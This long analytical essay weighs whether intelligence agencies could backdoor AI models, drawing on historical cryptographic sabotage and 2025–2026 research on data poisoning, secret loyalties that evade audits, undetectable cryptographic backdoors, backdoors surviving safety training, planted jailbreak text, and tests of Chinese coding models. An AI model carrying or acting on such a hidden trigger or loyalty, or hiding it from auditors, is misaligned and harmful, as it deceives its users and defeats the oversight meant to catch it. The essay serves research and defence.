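### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing NSA hacking tools. The tools exploited flaws the agency had found and kept secret, not backdoors it had planted, but the leak still shows what happens when attackers get a working tool instead of a method.

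In April 2017 the group released EternalBlue, which could take control of a Windows computer over a network without its user doing anything. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Four weeks after the release, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. It infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

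NotPetya followed in June. It entered many companies through a tampered update to Ukrainian accounting software, then spread inside their networks and made their data unrecoverable. The White House later blamed the Russian military and estimated the damage at about $10 billion. NotPetya used EternalBlue and another leaked tool. It also stole passwords, which let it reach patched computers, so it would have done some of that damage without the leak.

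The leaked tools were useful because the NSA had already found the flaws and made the attacks reliable. The tools needed no secret key, and a huge number of vulnerable computers were already connected to networks. By contrast, someone who had read Shumow and Ferguson still needed either the NSA's secret number or a way to replace Q inside a product, as the intruder did at Juniper.

Working code does not always make an attack easy. A forger using the MD5 collision program that Stevens and his colleagues released in 2009 still had to predict the details of a certificate.

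A strong agency may also need a leak less than others do. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group linked to China had used versions of some of the NSA's tools more than a year before the April 2017 leak. The group may have reconstructed them from an attack it observed. The leak gave criminals and less capable states attacks that they might not have been able to build themselves.

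### How strong the evidence is

The evidence that releases helped attackers is strongest for the leaked tools, because investigators found the NSA's methods inside WannaCry and NotPetya. The evidence is weaker for Flame, whose makers probably borrowed from published work but could have found the same pattern themselves. The only evidence for Juniper and Dual_EC_DRBG is that relevant research came first.

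Inman feared the opposite, that published research would help an agency's targets defend themselves. If he was right, papers on backdoors can damage an agency that already uses secret ones, because its targets learn from them what to check. States with less expertise of their own have the most to learn from those papers about planting backdoors, but too little is public about their operations to tell whether they learned from them.

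## Which parts of these operations carry over to AI models?

An agency could reach an AI model by much the same routes it used for cipher machines, standards and routers. In the models that researchers have tested, planting a simple hidden behaviour takes little tampering. Making that behaviour as precise, lasting and exclusive as the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor is much harder. Defenders also have a harder task than with ordinary software, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code.

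### The four routes

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text in an enormous collection, much of it taken from the public web. In post-training, which includes fine-tuning, the developer uses a much smaller set of chosen examples to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. An attacker can interfere with either stage or with the finished weights.

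| Historical route | AI counterpart | What the attacker needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning or coercing the maker (Crypto AG) | A state that owns, directs or legally compels an AI developer | Cooperative managers | Staff who handle the training data may notice |
| Weakening a shared standard (Dual_EC_DRBG) | Poisoning a public dataset, or a base model that many products build on | For public data, only the ability to publish online | The developer may never use the data, or may filter it out |
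| Interdiction (the NSA's router implants) | Altering or swapping the weights between developer and user | Access to where the files are stored or downloaded | A signature made before the swap exposes it |
| A trusted insider (xz Utils) | An employee who prepares training data or runs the training | A job at the company, or an employee's account | Access controls, logs and colleagues |

A state can gain power over a developer through the law as well as through ownership. Sawers (2026), in *Trojan force*, points out that China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work on request, though this is not evidence that any developer has received such a request. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about a company's executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access.

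Public datasets and base models are the closest thing AI has to a shared standard. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many companies download an existing one and adapt it, and a backdoor in the original could pass into all their products. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, consider it impractical for any one organisation to vet all the outside data and models it relies on. Their report concludes IARPA's research programme on backdoored models. IARPA funds research for the US intelligence agencies.

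Certification rules pushed companies to use the NSA's original points, but nothing makes a developer train on a particular web page. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of poisoning "spray and pray", though they cite one apparent success. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules. The source is an account that the researcher co-wrote.

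Weights are easier to protect in transit than parcels. A developer can sign the file or publish its hash, and users can check that their copy matches. If an agency altered one customer's copy, that copy's hash would differ from everyone else's. This is a much better check than Cisco's customers had. But a developer can still sign weights that are already compromised, as SolarWinds did with its update, so Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing and checking them at every stage of development.

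Insiders have an advantage in poisoning post-training data, because most of it is private. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet it less strictly than web data, since they expect strangers to poison the web but may underestimate the threat from their own staff. An insider can also study the company's filters and write examples that get past them.

### How much poisoned data it takes

In earlier experiments on pretraining, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would mean 260 million poisoned tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues needed only about 420,000 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

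This is the experiment behind Banerjee and Aarne's figure of 250 documents. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. 250 documents were enough for the attack to succeed even on the largest models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. No attack with 100 documents succeeded.

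The researchers planted a harmless behaviour in these models, which was to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. This would be of little use to an intelligence agency, and a user would notice it at once. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions.

The researchers also tested poisoning fine-tuning data, where the hidden behaviour was more serious because the model complied with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But an attacker normally needs inside access to tamper with fine-tuning data.

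Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a language model of any size. That may be right, since the number needed hardly changed across a twentyfold range of model sizes, but the largest models in use have far more than 13 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned examples, and whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training.

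### A loyalty that auditors could not find

More complicated behaviour probably needs more examples. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to output a fixed sentence in response to a fixed phrase. It did so every time after fewer than 900 training examples. They then trained models to favour a particular politician in certain circumstances, which took about 60,000 conversations and worked only about 70 percent of the time.

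The paper calls this second behaviour a narrow secret loyalty. If a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The training data included conversations in which the circumstances didn't match or the politician was a different one, and the model refused. As a result, the three main models, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, showed the behaviour in at most 2.5 percent of test conversations where the circumstances didn't match and at most 1 percent of those with a different politician.

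Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using five techniques, such as asking directly about loyalties or writing the start of an answer for the model to finish. They varied what the auditor knew:

| What the auditor knew | Detection rate in the three main models |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and the circumstances that activate this one | 0% |
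| That loyalties exist, and which politician this one favours | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |

The 17 percent is five responses out of 30. An automated auditing program did no better until it was given both the politician's identity and the circumstances. Even then the results were hard to interpret. The trained models showed the behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of the program's conversations, but the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of them before it was trained to be loyal.

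An auditor could test every combination of politician and circumstance, but with 200 politicians, 50 possible circumstances and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take 200,000 conversations. All these audits were also black-box, meaning the auditors could only give the models text and read the answers. Lamerton and Roger expect methods that examine the model's internals to do better.

Inspecting the training data was more promising. Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, then asked another AI model to rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mixture were. When 12.5 percent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25 percent, three of five were, and at about 3 percent, one of three was.

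These counts are very small, and they measure how often the monitor's alarms were right, not how many poisoned conversations it missed. A sample of 100 should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations respectively, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. But a developer doesn't need to catch them all, because catching one could prompt an investigation.

A more careful attacker might leave nothing for data monitoring to detect. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Data monitoring also depends on an honest developer. It could stop an outsider or a lone employee, but a customer who receives only the weights has no data to check, and a state that controls the developer would ignore any warning.

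### A backdoor with a secret key

The trained backdoors described so far have no equivalent of the secret number behind Dual_EC_DRBG. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can have a backdoor that works only with a secret key. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model passes all the bank's tests, but the company keeps a key it can use to work out how to change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it.

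In one version of the backdoor, the company adds a hidden check for a digital signature to an ordinary classifier. If small details of the input form a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it answers normally. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can make one. If the signature method is secure, the bank could send applications to the model for years without finding one that the tampered and honest versions treat differently. Even if the bank got hold of some doctored applications, it could not make a new one.

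This version works for any classifier, but the proof shows only that black-box testing can't detect it. Someone who could examine the model itself might find the parts that check the signature.

A second version is undetectable even to an inspector who has the weights and the training data. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, those using "random Fourier features" and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. Both put the input through many randomly chosen calculations and combine the results. The dishonest trainer follows the normal procedure but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers to follow a pattern.

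In the Fourier version, each calculation is a wave, and the key is a small shift of the input that moves every wave by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of each result, so the decision flips. An inspector would have to solve a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, to tell the rigged numbers from untampered ones. Cryptographers believe no computer can solve this problem efficiently. The proof for the other kind of network relies on a different problem that they also believe to be hard.

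This is very close to what the NSA could have done with P and Q, and the remedy is similar. Hashing a public string would have ruled out a rigged Q, and the bank could likewise supply the random numbers itself or generate them jointly with others. But Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this works only if the bank has already fixed the training method and needs only the company's computers. The remedy is much harder to apply if the bank is paying for the company's expertise.

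The second proof does not cover transformers, the much more complicated networks behind today's language models. NIST researchers Bajcsy and Bros (2024) note in *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* that it is poorly understood how the theory's assumptions scale to models used in practice. Their simulation uses at most 64 artificial neurons to sort points on a plane into blue and orange. It replaces the digital signature with a simple checksum that has at most a few hundred possible values. In one example, 13 ordinary points happened to match the secret key and changed colour, an accident that a real signature would make extremely unlikely. The simulation is useful for teaching the idea but is very weak evidence that the backdoor would work in a large model.

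### Where trained backdoors are weaker

Unlike the backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, a trained backdoor usually works only some of the time, and it may also activate when the attacker doesn't want it to. When Lamerton and Roger excluded conversations in which the model refused, it favoured the wrong politician in 19 percent of tests. Most of those politicians were politically similar to the right one, so the model had apparently learned to favour a group instead of one person.

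Inputs other than the planted trigger may also activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words set off harmful responses in backdoored models, and The Hacker News reports Microsoft's finding that partial or approximate versions of a trigger can work. But Souly and colleagues found that similar-looking phrases rarely activated their backdoors, so how closely an input must match the trigger seems to depend on how the attacker trains the model.

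Even a precise trigger phrase works like a password, so anyone who finds it in the training data or sees it in a log can use it. By contrast, seeing one of Goldwasser and colleagues' doctored inputs doesn't help anyone make another. A backdoor trained to respond to a phrase therefore gives an agency NOBUS access only until someone else learns the phrase.

A backdoor in an AI model may not stay useful for long. Crypto AG's customers used some machines for decades, but OpenAI went from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in about four years, going by the dates Reese and colleagues give. An agency that backdoors one model may have to start again with the next. Poisoned text that stays on the web might also get into the new model's training data, but the agency couldn't count on it. Open-weight models are a better target in this respect, because a company that has built a product on one can keep running the old version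 indefinitely.

Further training can also weaken a backdoor before anyone uses it, though *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) made this seem less likely. By Lamerton and Roger's summary, the paper showed that backdoors can survive safety training, and that training a model on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour can teach it to hide the backdoor instead of removing it.

The evidence since then is mixed. Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, then continued its pretraining on clean text. The backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes a different backdoor that still worked about 40 percent of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. That rate might be enough for an agency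 stealing documents, since it could keep trying.

Some specialised methods can do better than ordinary retraining at removing backdoors. Latent adversarial training, for example, disturbs the model's internal calculations during training instead of changing the text it reads. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it made backdoors easier to remove in the models tested, even when the defenders did not know the trigger. But Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

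### Looking inside the model

Someone could have compared two versions of xz Utils, but comparing two versions of a model is much less useful. It shows only that billions of numbers have changed, as they do in any training.

Researchers can extract some meaning from those numbers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler patterns. Some patterns identified prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other patterns could prevent the switch. However, the researchers already knew the trigger, unlike a buyer inspecting a suspicious model.

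A probe is a simpler tool that looks for one sign in the model's internal activity. *Sleeper Agents* prompted follow-up work on probes that could detect when a model was about to misbehave. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the best probes ranked such a case as more suspicious than a normal one over 99 percent of the time. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger to build them. But such a probe can raise an alarm only when someone uses the trigger, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking it beforehand. Lamerton and Roger add that it might not work on models that an attacker has trained to evade it.

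### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for checking open-weight models before use, in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*. The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to poison them. It first gets the model to produce memorised text and picks out distinctive fragments, then tests each fragment as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the model's output much less random and to produce an unusual pattern of attention, the process by which the model relates words to one another. The method requires no retraining and no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

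*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is a good result, but 13 clean models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 13, and would be of little use on a site with thousands of models. The evaluation also included no models with more than 14 billion parameters.

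Microsoft also acknowledges that the scanner has some limits, according to The Hacker News. It needs the model's files, so outsiders can't use it on proprietary models. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it won't detect every kind of backdoor. When the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one request to the next, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of the six models.

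Triggers that aren't fixed phrases may be even harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor activated when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was an ordinary question about the fourth book and would not have activated the backdoor. The test covered only one model and part of the scanner's method, but a secret loyalty like Lamerton and Roger's also has no fixed phrase for the model to memorise.

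### The TrojAI programme

IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019 to find out whether a buyer could detect a backdoor in a finished model without seeing how it was trained. Test teams built collections of clean and backdoored models, and competing research teams had to tell the two kinds apart. The programme began with image classifiers and simple language tasks, and turned to large language models after Meta released its LLaMA weights in February 2023.

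Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the teams in the competition had similar models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor were too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. Methods that worked for images often failed for text, and adapting them took substantial work.

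The teams also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. For example, a classifier trained mostly on pictures of cows in fields may learn to recognise grass instead of cows, and an attacker who notices this can exploit it. Such weaknesses make sabotage harder to prove, because a developer can say that the model picked up an odd trigger by accident, and this may be true. That excuse was less plausible for the NSA with Dual_EC_DRBG, because somebody had to choose Q.

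Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say that the range of possible inputs and subtle new triggers make traditional detection methods obsolete. Results from Microsoft's scanner, announced 12 days after the date on their report, suggest that this claim is too pessimistic for triggers that are fixed phrases in small and medium-sized models. The claim may well be right for triggers based on a topic or the context of a conversation, which an agency would probably prefer if it wanted a backdoor to pass testing.

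## Is there evidence that a state has put a backdoor into an AI model?

As of late November 2026, no public case has been confirmed. The nearest thing to evidence is a set of tests in which Chinese models wrote less secure code on certain topics or for certain customers. Sabotage could explain those results, but so could unintended side effects of political training, and nobody has shown that the weaker code was deliberate.

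There is no confirmed case, but this is only mildly reassuring because current detection tools are poor at finding backdoors triggered by a topic or context.

### What would count as proof

To prove that a state had backdoored a model, an investigator would need a trigger that others could test. The model would have to misbehave reliably when the trigger was present and behave normally otherwise. The investigator would also need evidence that someone planted the behaviour on purpose, such as poisoned training data, internal documents or an insider's testimony, and evidence connecting that person to a government.

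Few of the historical cases meet this standard. Crypto AG does, but only because the agencies' own histories leaked. The tampering at Juniper was clearly deliberate, but the link to China is less certain.

Intent is even harder to prove for an AI model, because models also pick up odd triggers by accident. The table applies the standard to the main public claims about Chinese models.

| Claim | Has anyone shown a trigger? | Was it deliberate? | Is there a link to the state? |
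|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 writes weaker code on topics sensitive in Beijing | Partly. Flaws become more common, but most of the code is still sound | Not shown, and the testers think it unlikely | Chinese law requires political controls, but no known order concerns code |
| Qwen3-Coder writes weaker code for American customers | Partly. Two companies found it using different tests | Not shown | None shown |
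| Chinese open-weight models may carry hidden risks | No specific trigger | Not shown | State support and legal power over the developers |

The text that Pliny the Liberator planted in DeepSeek R1's training data comes closer to a demonstrated backdoor than any of these, but Pliny is a private researcher.

### Weaker code on politically sensitive topics

The American security company CrowdStrike tested the downloaded weights of DeepSeek-R1, so filters on DeepSeek's own app could not have affected the results. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks, each combined with 121 versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a request). One version told the model it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The company ran each combination five times, for a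 total of 30,250 requests per model.

The customer was irrelevant to the tasks, so naming one should not have changed the code's security. R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when no customer was named, but 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The code was also significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, or Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans.

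Each version of the prompt covered 250 requests, so the Tibet result amounts to about 20 extra vulnerable programs. With 120 versions compared against the baseline, one or two increases that large could easily occur by chance. The similar results for several topics that Beijing considers sensitive are stronger evidence than the Tibet figure alone.

CrowdStrike used another AI model to rate the code. A human checked 85 responses and found the model correct in about 91 percent of them. Mistakes spread evenly across topics would tend to hide a real difference between them. The mistakes could create a false difference if the model rated code as worse when it mentioned certain groups, but CrowdStrike does not report testing for this.

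In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur group. The site looked finished, but anyone could open its page for managing users' accounts without logging in. Severe flaws appeared every time they repeated the request. R1's mistakes on a website for a football fan club were much less serious.

This would be a crude backdoor. R1 usually wrote secure code even when the supposed trigger was present, and it often wrote vulnerable code without the trigger. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1 was asked for code in the programming language PHP but wrote invalid PHP, which would be useless to a spy because it wouldn't run. The flaws also wouldn't give China exclusive access, since anyone who found them could use them.

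A saboteur who cared most about deniability might still accept those drawbacks, so CrowdStrike's results do not rule out sabotage. But they do not look like the result of an attempt to build a precise or dependable backdoor.

### Weaker code for American customers

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that works for the government, tested whether models write worse code for the United States. Its *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026) compares four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The refusal rates in the table come from Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. They cover mock US government tasks on subjects sensitive in China, such as an app for Chinese whistleblowers.

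| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government customer | Refusals of sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models tested, including the American one. A buyer who avoided every Chinese model because of this test would reject the one that did best.

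The study provides less evidence than its size suggests. The main report gives the number of trials as more than 2,800, and Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code? (Technical Appendix)* gives it as 3,389. Only 1,016 of the 3,389 produced a vulnerability score, because the models refused so many requests. That is about 200 per model on average, divided among many combinations of task and customer. Booz Allen published no margins of error for the changes in the table.

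The 130 percent figure compares code for a US government agency with code for no named customer. If Qwen3-Coder wrote equally weak code for a Chinese government agency, the cause would be something about government work, not a bias against the United States. Booz Allen included a Chinese agency in its tests but did not publish the figure for it.

Its account of the refusals is also inconsistent. The researchers paired requests about China with nearly identical ones about Russia, which is a good way to check whether a model refuses military or police work in general. According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the version about China "in all cases" and accepted the one about Russia. That cannot be right if DeepSeek refused only 8 percent of the sensitive tasks.

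Booz Allen did not claim sabotage. It found no backdoors in the code the models wrote and had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws intentionally. The lack of backdoors in that code does not rule out a backdoor in the models, because a model trained to write ordinary mistakes for certain customers would itself have one. The four Chinese developers did not respond when Fox News asked for comment.

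Hirundo, a company that edits AI models to remove unwanted behaviour, ran a stricter test on a compact version of Qwen3-Coder. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports that the model built the same web service hundreds of times for different customers. The service let people sign up and store a secret. Hirundo then attacked each running app and counted it as hackable only if an attack worked, which is better evidence of danger than an AI judge's opinion of the code.

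The company built 190 apps for a US defence contractor and 190 for a Chinese one. The American contractor's apps were 19 percent more likely to be hackable. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. Even when the model was told to write secure code, the American contractor's apps were 27 percent more likely to be hackable than a neutral customer's, though this comparison used only 70 apps per prompt.

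These are relative increases, so how strong they are as evidence depends on how often the apps were hackable to begin with. Rises from 60 to 71 percent and from 10 to 12 percent are both relative increases of roughly 19 percent. With 190 apps on each side, the first would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance, but the second would mean only about four extra hackable apps. The three headline results also use different customers, flaws or instructions, so a chance difference is more likely to appear among them than in a single comparison chosen in advance.

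Luria describes the earlier findings by CrowdStrike and Booz Allen as "early evidence of backdoors", a claim neither company made. He also presents Hirundo's work as the first proof that the weakness is in the weights, but CrowdStrike had already tested downloaded weights without any outside filter.

All three companies sell something that these fears put in more demand. CrowdStrike sells security software, Booz Allen sells AI evaluations, and Hirundo sells the model editing that it says fixed Qwen3-Coder. Their results may be right, but tests by researchers with nothing to sell would be more convincing.

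### Does the customer usually affect security?

Academic studies give some idea of how much irrelevant context normally changes the code a model writes. *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) tested whether models write more or less secure code for different industries, including defence, government and nuclear power. It covered 5,355 evaluations of seven models, among them DeepSeek R1 and a Qwen3 model.

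Automatic scanners flagged 14.0 percent of programs written from plain prompts and 11.4 percent of those written for a particular industry. The difference was not statistically significant, and none of the eight industries differed reliably from the baseline. When only the terminology changed and the task stayed the same, the scanners flagged 13.2 percent. The choice of model affected the rate more than the industry or the terminology did.

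This makes it less likely that merely mentioning important or secret work leads a model to write weaker code. But the study did not vary nationality or politics, so it does not contradict the tests of Chinese models. Its scanners also missed many flaws. People checked 90 programs from categories where the scanners had flagged nothing and found that 24 were vulnerable. Booz Allen reports that standard scanners missed flaws in its test too.

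In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) varied the developer's nationality, gender and experience. They collected more than 35,000 programs from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Describing the developer made Gemini's programs less likely to work, by 1.54 percentage points on average, and GPT-OSS's more likely to work. It had no systematic effect on security.

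Irrelevant details about a person can therefore change a model's code without anyone planning it. But neither study found the kind of security gap that the three companies reported, so ordinary sensitivity to context probably doesn't fully explain that gap. A useful next step would be to run Hirundo's attacks on American and European models with the same list of customers. If those models also wrote weaker code for particular countries, the Chinese results would look much less suspicious.

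### Political training with side effects

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and prohibit content that threatens national unity. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow these rules, and R1 may have learned to associate Falun Gong or the Uyghurs with something bad. It might then write worse code when a prompt mentioned them, even if nobody had given it an example of bad code. CrowdStrike suggests this is emergent misalignment, in which training a model in one narrow area unexpectedly changes its behaviour in others.

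R1's reasoning, which users can read, gives this some support. The model refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of these cases, the reasoning included a remark that the group was sensitive, a decision to focus on the technical task, and a detailed plan, but the answer was a one-line refusal. Political training evidently affected the model's responses to programming requests whose only political content was the customer's name.

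Booz Allen found something similar in MiniMax M2.5. When asked for code for an air-defence system, the model cited a rule against helping with military work but wrote the code anyway. The code had more flaws than usual and relied on six software components that did not exist. Conflicting instructions seem a better explanation than sabotage, since code that depends on nonexistent components usually fails as soon as someone runs it.

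The explanation works less well for Qwen3-Coder. Chinese censors have an obvious reason to train a model to avoid the topic of Tibetan independence, but much less reason to train it not to build an administration page for an American agency. The model might have absorbed hostility to the US government from its training data, but this is a guess. Kimi K2.5 also fits the explanation poorly. It refused many sensitive tasks, so it had presumably received political training, yet its code was no worse when written for the US government.

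Kimi's result also counts against the idea that Beijing ordered all its AI companies to sabotage code for American customers. Beijing could still have ordered one company to do so.

The best test of the innocent explanation would be to add only political training to a model without it and see whether it wrote worse code. Hirundo did roughly the reverse, removing what it calls the model's Chinese Communist Party alignment, and found that all three security gaps disappeared. On ten other programming tasks, the edited model still built working apps as often as the original.

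We would expect this if the weak code was a side effect of political training, but a deliberate backdoor that relied on the same political associations might disappear too. Hirundo has published the edited model, so others can check whether the gaps are gone. To find out why the gaps existed, though, investigators would probably need Alibaba's training data or someone who worked on it.

### What American officials allege

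In September 2025, CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, published tests of DeepSeek's models. It found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. When testers used a common method of getting around safety rules, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

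These weaknesses are serious, but a developer that put less effort into security would produce them without any secret plan. Any attacker can use them, including one attacking a Chinese company. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated more of the Chinese government's misleading claims than American models did. It did not report finding a backdoor.

The most prominent political accusation came on 20 November 2026, when the House Select Committee on China announced, in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), a joint report with the House Homeland Security Committee on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The two chairmen had spent seven months examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

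In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

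According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public learned that Cursor's main model was built on a Chinese one only after an independent developer identified it. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and said replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

But the Huawei comparison is about dependence, and a product can be risky to depend on without containing a backdoor. The 2012 committee did not publish a working backdoor in Huawei's equipment either. Its main concern was that Huawei might be unable to refuse Beijing. A downloaded model also differs from a router because its owner can run it without any connection to the developer. A hidden behaviour could then harm the owner only through what the model produced or did, such as the code it wrote.

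On security, the committees found that Chinese models can differ from others "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and notes that any AI system might have risks that are hard to detect. The report cites research on insecure code and politically sensitive topics, but Uren, Bot Mutiny and Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, mention no allegation that a Chinese developer planted a backdoor. The report's classified annex could contain stronger evidence, but the public cannot assess it.

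Some of the other dangers the committees describe come from the models being open. They cite a test in which someone removed most of the safeguards from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu for an estimated $4,400, cutting its refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. Removing safeguards helps anyone who wants to misuse the model, but it doesn't give China secret access to anyone's systems.

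A Department of Homeland Security order already excludes DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, and the committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese-developed models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". A government or company can reasonably avoid a supplier it doesn't trust without first finding a backdoor, so these decisions are not evidence that anyone found one.

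### China's accusations against American companies

China has made similar accusations about American technology. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator said American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include location tracking. It also said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

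Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote off switches, and argued that building them in would help hackers. It cited the Clipper Chip as an example of why such schemes fail. China did not publish technical evidence of a backdoor. As with the Supermicro story, if a physical chip had a hidden function, investigators should be able to show it to others. China also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases of the H20, because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips.

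The suspicion had some basis, since members of Congress had proposed requiring location checks. But a proposal for future chips does not show that the H20 had such a function. China's regulator and the House committees each relied partly on what the other country's government might compel a company to do.

In July 2026 China warned of a backdoor in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Claude Code can read files and run commands on a developer's computer, so a hidden function in it could do real damage. But the warning concerned the program on the user's computer, not the weights of the model it connects to. Investigators can examine the program with ordinary software analysis and record what it sends over the network, so a claim about it is much easier to check than a claim about a backdoor in a model's weights.

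## How much would published AI backdoor research help an intelligence agency?

A single paper would probably be of little help to a large agency that already knows how to backdoor models. It could help much more if the agency has good spies and hackers but few machine-learning experts. The public evidence doesn't show which description fits the NSA or its rivals, but based on it, I think the big agencies are probably competent in this field without being years ahead.

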